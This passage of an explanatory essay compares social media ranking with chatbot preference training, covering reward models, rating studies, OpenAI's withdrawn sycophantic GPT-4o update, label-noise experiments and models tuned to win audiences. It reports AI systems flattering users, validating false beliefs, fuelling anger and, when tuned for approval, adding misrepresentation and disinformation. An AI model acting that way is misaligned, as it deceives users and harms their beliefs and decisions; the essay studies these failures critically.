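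Six months of data from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are more informative. Stray and colleagues cite industry evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so the changes in time spent probably weren't just a response to novelty. But the study included only people who kept the extension for at least a week, and it didn't measure whether anyone stayed on a platform for years.

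People also reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative rankings overall, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced some posts in people's feeds with posts from accounts they didn't follow. Add News reduced polarization but made the feed less pleasant, while the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarization without a significant decline in experience.

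Removing hostile posts altogether may do more harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues followed 664 people for six weeks in the experiment on toxicity and mental health. Hiding toxic content worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points. Some members of the control group had the same proportion of posts hidden at random, and their mental health didn't change, so the harm came from losing toxic posts rather than from having a shorter feed.

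Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which suggests that people lost some contact with others along with the hostility. The effect on mental health was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. It was 0.17 standard deviations among people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 among X users, but only 0.01 among Reddit users, who gather around topics more than personal connections. Some engagement with toxic posts may therefore reflect an interest in what friends and allies are arguing about, and a platform that hid every hostile post would lose that engagement too. The researchers suggest putting toxic posts behind warning labels that users can click through, or moderating posts from peers more lightly than posts from influencers and institutions.

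## What ratings of chatbot answers encode

Chatbots also learn from people's reactions, but unlike a feed, a chatbot writes the content that people react to. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to give answers that people prefer. They use ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and pairwise votes, in which someone picks the better of two answers to the same question.

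### From votes to a reward model

People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their votes. It gives each answer a score, r. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

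If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 0.4 points raises that chance to about 60%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores so that answers people chose score higher than answers they rejected. The chatbot then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

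Suppose a flattering answer wins 55% of votes against an equally good plain one. The reward model would learn to give flattery an extra 0.2 points. The effect on the chatbot depends on how strongly training favors high scores. A common method maximizes the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model's behavior. If flattery is the only difference between two answers, this method multiplies the odds of the flattering one by e^(0.2/β). A chatbot that originally flattered users in 10% of answers would then flatter them in about 45% with β at 0.1, and in 86% with β at 0.05. Training can therefore turn a small bias in the votes into a large one in the answers, much as the AI trained on slightly biased judgements of faces exaggerated their bias.

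The scores themselves may be less fragile. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies systems that infer what people want from what they do. It proves that a tiny bias can cause an arbitrarily large error if it falls on exactly the actions in the data. But under more natural conditions, the expected squared error is at most a fixed multiple of the gap between how people act and how the system assumes they act. One condition is, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes people less likely to choose it. This limit doesn't cover the effects of then training a chatbot toward the highest scores.

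### How this differs from ranking a feed

Reward models and feeds both learn to predict people's reactions and favor whatever they predict will get the best one. Collecting reactions from more people reduces individual noise but does not remove a bias those people share. A chatbot can put flattery into every answer, though, while a feed can only promote posts that someone has written.

Pairwise votes have an advantage over clicks on a feed. Both answers respond to the same question, so the appeal of the topic cancels out, as the importance of the story did in Upworthy's headline tests. The developer can also randomize the order of the answers.

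ChatGPT's users and visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by votes, often judge answers to their own questions, while paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's. An answer can therefore please the person voting by agreeing with what they have just said, whereas a public post can't adapt to each reader.

Developers also combine votes with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written guidelines, and whether users like the answers. Each signal has a weight, so a bias in user ratings may shrink or disappear in the total, just as a bias in how often people share posts may in a feed's ranking formula.

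### Length, formatting and confidence

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured which traits are associated with the answers people vote for. It used a language model to label which of two answers showed more of each trait, then compared the labels with people's votes. The table covers 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena in the summer of 2024. "Strength" is roughly the share of pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost.

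| Trait of the answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| Longer | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Formatting is more strongly associated with votes than correctness is, but voters don't necessarily care more about it. Two answers nearly always differ in layout, while both may be correct, so correctness can decide fewer votes. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so some of the preference for length may be a preference for that information.

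Other groups also favor longer answers. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, this preference was weaker among experts (a strength of 0.30–0.32) than among non-experts (0.37). In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics, people again favored longer and more confident answers, but they preferred a more polite and less casual tone than Arena voters did.

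The result for confidence is less certain, because judges rate confidence differently. In a separate comparison of newer models, a Gemini model rated GPT-5.1's answers as less confident than GPT-4o's (−0.12), while a Claude model rated them as more confident (0.44).

These findings are all correlations. Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated single features by having a language model rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models they tested chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Reward models roughly matched people's choices on structure. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, because they favored these features far more than people did.

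The reward models may have learned to favor jargon from a slight pattern in their training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. A reward model can therefore exaggerate a weak preference in its training data, or favor a feature that people dislike when they see it in isolation. The artificial rewrites may have made the features unusually obvious to people, which would widen the gap between their preferences and the model's.

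In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena that had many of the traits that win votes. Findeis and colleagues found that, in nearly every comparison, its answers were longer and more enthusiastic than those of the publicly released version and used more bold and italic text, with strengths of at least 0.95. Tuning for votes would produce these differences, but the comparison can't show why Meta built the model that way.

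### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of honesty. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that language models tend to give answers that users rate highly rather than answers that are true. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

Newer evidence is divided on whether people prefer sycophancy. In the rewriting experiment, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. But the flattery was heavy-handed, with phrases such as "your insightful question". Participants also judged replies to opinions attributed to someone else, so the experiment doesn't show whether people like a chatbot to agree with their own opinions.

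The Claude ratings come closer to testing that. In more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, a classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a suspicion that relatives were spying on them. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, the most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, whichever kind of distortion they risked.

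This doesn't show that the validation caused the higher ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and people who seek reassurance may rate chatbots more generously than others do. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

The ratings also depended on whether users had noticed any harm. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but much lower ratings to those in which they had acted on the chatbot's advice or moral judgements and seemed to regret it. A user can therefore give a conversation an immediate thumbs-up and only later recognize that it harmed them. The two-selves model describes this gap between impulse and reflection.

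A reward model doesn't necessarily learn the bias in user ratings. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite distorting replies, Claude wrote up to 32 answers and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share of distorting replies. The other goals in training may have offset users' taste for validation without reversing it. The prompts were artificial and the model that graded the replies for distortion was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

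People may also reward a chatbot for doing whatever they ask. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) introduces a way to find the preferences in a dataset without specifying them in advance. It reports that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. A developer can thus correct this bias by overruling some votes, but must first decide that those votes were wrong.

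### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had judged the behavior unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. The next day, it began returning users to an earlier version.

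OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account on May 2 said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This signal can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought it had probably amplified the model's shift toward them. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

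Changing the signals' weights can make training reward flattery overall even if each signal scores it as before, just as changing a feed's weights can reorder its posts. OpenAI did not report its weights or the result of removing only the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The company had also given the update to a small group of users, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage compared well with those for the existing model. But if people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a test based on approval will have the same bias as a training signal based on approval, and testing more users would only have measured that approval more precisely. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like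 it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over it, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That weighting should help when people come to regret what a chatbot encouraged, but it would help less with false beliefs, since most of the Claude users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still expressed belief rather than regret.

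Some odd chatbot habits don't come from tastes that users share. For example, Findeis and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which OpenAI traced its models' excessive mentions of goblins to flawed personality training.

### Swapping the labels at random

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested what a reward model learns from noisy votes. Wu took 160,800 pairs of answers and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random fraction of them. Wu then trained two small networks, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and measured how closely their scores followed answer length.

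| Labels swapped | Correlation between length and score | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | – |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 17.4 |

Wu describes the link between length and reward as growing from 0.16 to 0.39, but those figures use different measures. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, like the others in the table, and depends on the size of the scores. The 0.39 is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. It was measured at 50% swapping, where the scores had bunched up near zero but longer answers still tended to score higher.

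Randomly swapping labels weakens any preference for length in them. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original votes, it wins only 54% after 30% of the labels are swapped. The evidence for accuracy and helpfulness weakens in the same proportion. A likely reason the correlation still rises is that a network can detect length easily but needs more clean examples to learn quality.

Swapping half of the labels at random removes any information about people's preferences, so the network can't have learned to favor longer answers from the votes. The remaining link between length and score must come from the network's own tendencies or from chance during training. Noise cancels in the average vote and leaves only what people share, but a reward model trained on limited, noisy data may rely more on surface features than the voters did.

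Developers could easily overlook this, because accuracy fell by less than a point with 10% of labels swapped. Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers and used the model trained on unswapped labels to judge their choices. The model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random, although the scores it gave its choices rose as it had more answers to choose from. The judge also tended to score longer answers higher, so it was an imperfect measure of quality.

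Large commercial reward models may be less sensitive to wrong labels. For the smaller network, swapping 16% of labels halved the typical gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, while for the larger one it took 33%. Which labels are wrong also matters. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed what the models learned, but swapping them on the clearest 30% did much less damage.

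People may not hold their preferences firmly when the choice is close. In another experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between answers, then sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had picked it. They didn't object to 91% of these swaps, and many explained why the answer they had rejected was better. This suggests that some votes are unstable, but the experiment doesn't show how many labels in a real dataset are wrong.

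### Models tuned to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, directly to win approval. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. For each product, candidate or article, an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini compared two messages. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and, in one version, on the audience's comments as well.

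With that version, the tuned Qwen beat the original in 57.5% of social media contests, and the tuned Llama won 55.9% of sales contests. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
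| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in social media posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Qwen's social media disinformation had the largest increase, 189%, but this was a rise of about three percentage points. Approval and deception did not always rise together. Llama's posts became more popular and less false, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more popular.

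The simulated audience compared the messages with each other and didn't check them against the source material. In one example, a tuned model wrote that a case for a Garmin watch was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Customers who can't check such a detail may find the pitch more informative.

Simulated audiences may also have different tastes from real ones, as language models did when judging flattery. El and Zou tested human preferences only for Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the tuned model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in approval carried over to them. But fewer than 3% of the tuned pitches contained a misrepresentation, so most of the gain must have come from something else. The experiment shows that tuning for approval can increase deception as a side effect, but it doesn't show that people prefer to be deceived.

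### Which social media biases carry over

The evidence on public sharing probably applies least to private conversations, because people share outrage partly to show loyalty to their group, and a chatbot's user has no audience. But a chatbot can still produce hostile answers by agreeing with someone who is already upset. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o fueled users' anger, and in some conversations Claude condemned a user's partner or encouraged a confrontation. These cases don't imply that most users want hostile answers.

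The social media findings are more relevant when a chatbot writes for the public. The populist messages in El and Zou's election task had to appeal to an audience, much as a politician's post does. A company that tuned a chatbot on the real engagement its posts received could teach it to write in whatever style people share most.

Curiosity seems to work differently in conversation. A headline can attract clicks by withholding information, but someone who asks a chatbot a question wants the answer, and Arena voters tend to mark down evasive replies. The ratings studies did not test whether people prefer negative or novel answers in general, and we can't infer this from the evidence on headlines and rumors.

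Length, formatting and a confident tone matter more in ratings of chatbot answers than in engagement with feeds. Someone who asks a question often can't tell whether the reply is correct, so they may rely on how thorough or assured it looks. Feeds have a similar problem with low-quality news, but people there also react to the author, the topic and the number of likes.

The bias toward agreement is the most specific to conversation, because it depends on the user as well as the answer. Two people with opposite opinions may both reward a chatbot for taking their side. The chatbot would then give them opposite answers, which could look balanced on average. It doesn't need a profile of either person, since the wording of a question often reveals what they think. OpenAI has also seen cases in which memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse. To detect this bias, testers need to ask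 the same question from opposing points of view and compare the replies.
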